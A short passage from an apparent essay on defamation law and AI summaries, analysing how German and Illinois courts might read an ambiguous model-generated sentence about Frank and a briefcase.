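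A court interpreting "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase" would consider who was reading it rather than what the model had planned. For a user with the report in front of her, the reasonable reading is that the boy was carrying the briefcase, so the summary is true. For a stranger who sees only the summary, both readings are reasonable. In that case, Frank could probably get a German court to ban the sentence unless the company clarified it, but neither that court nor one in Illinois would have to call it false.
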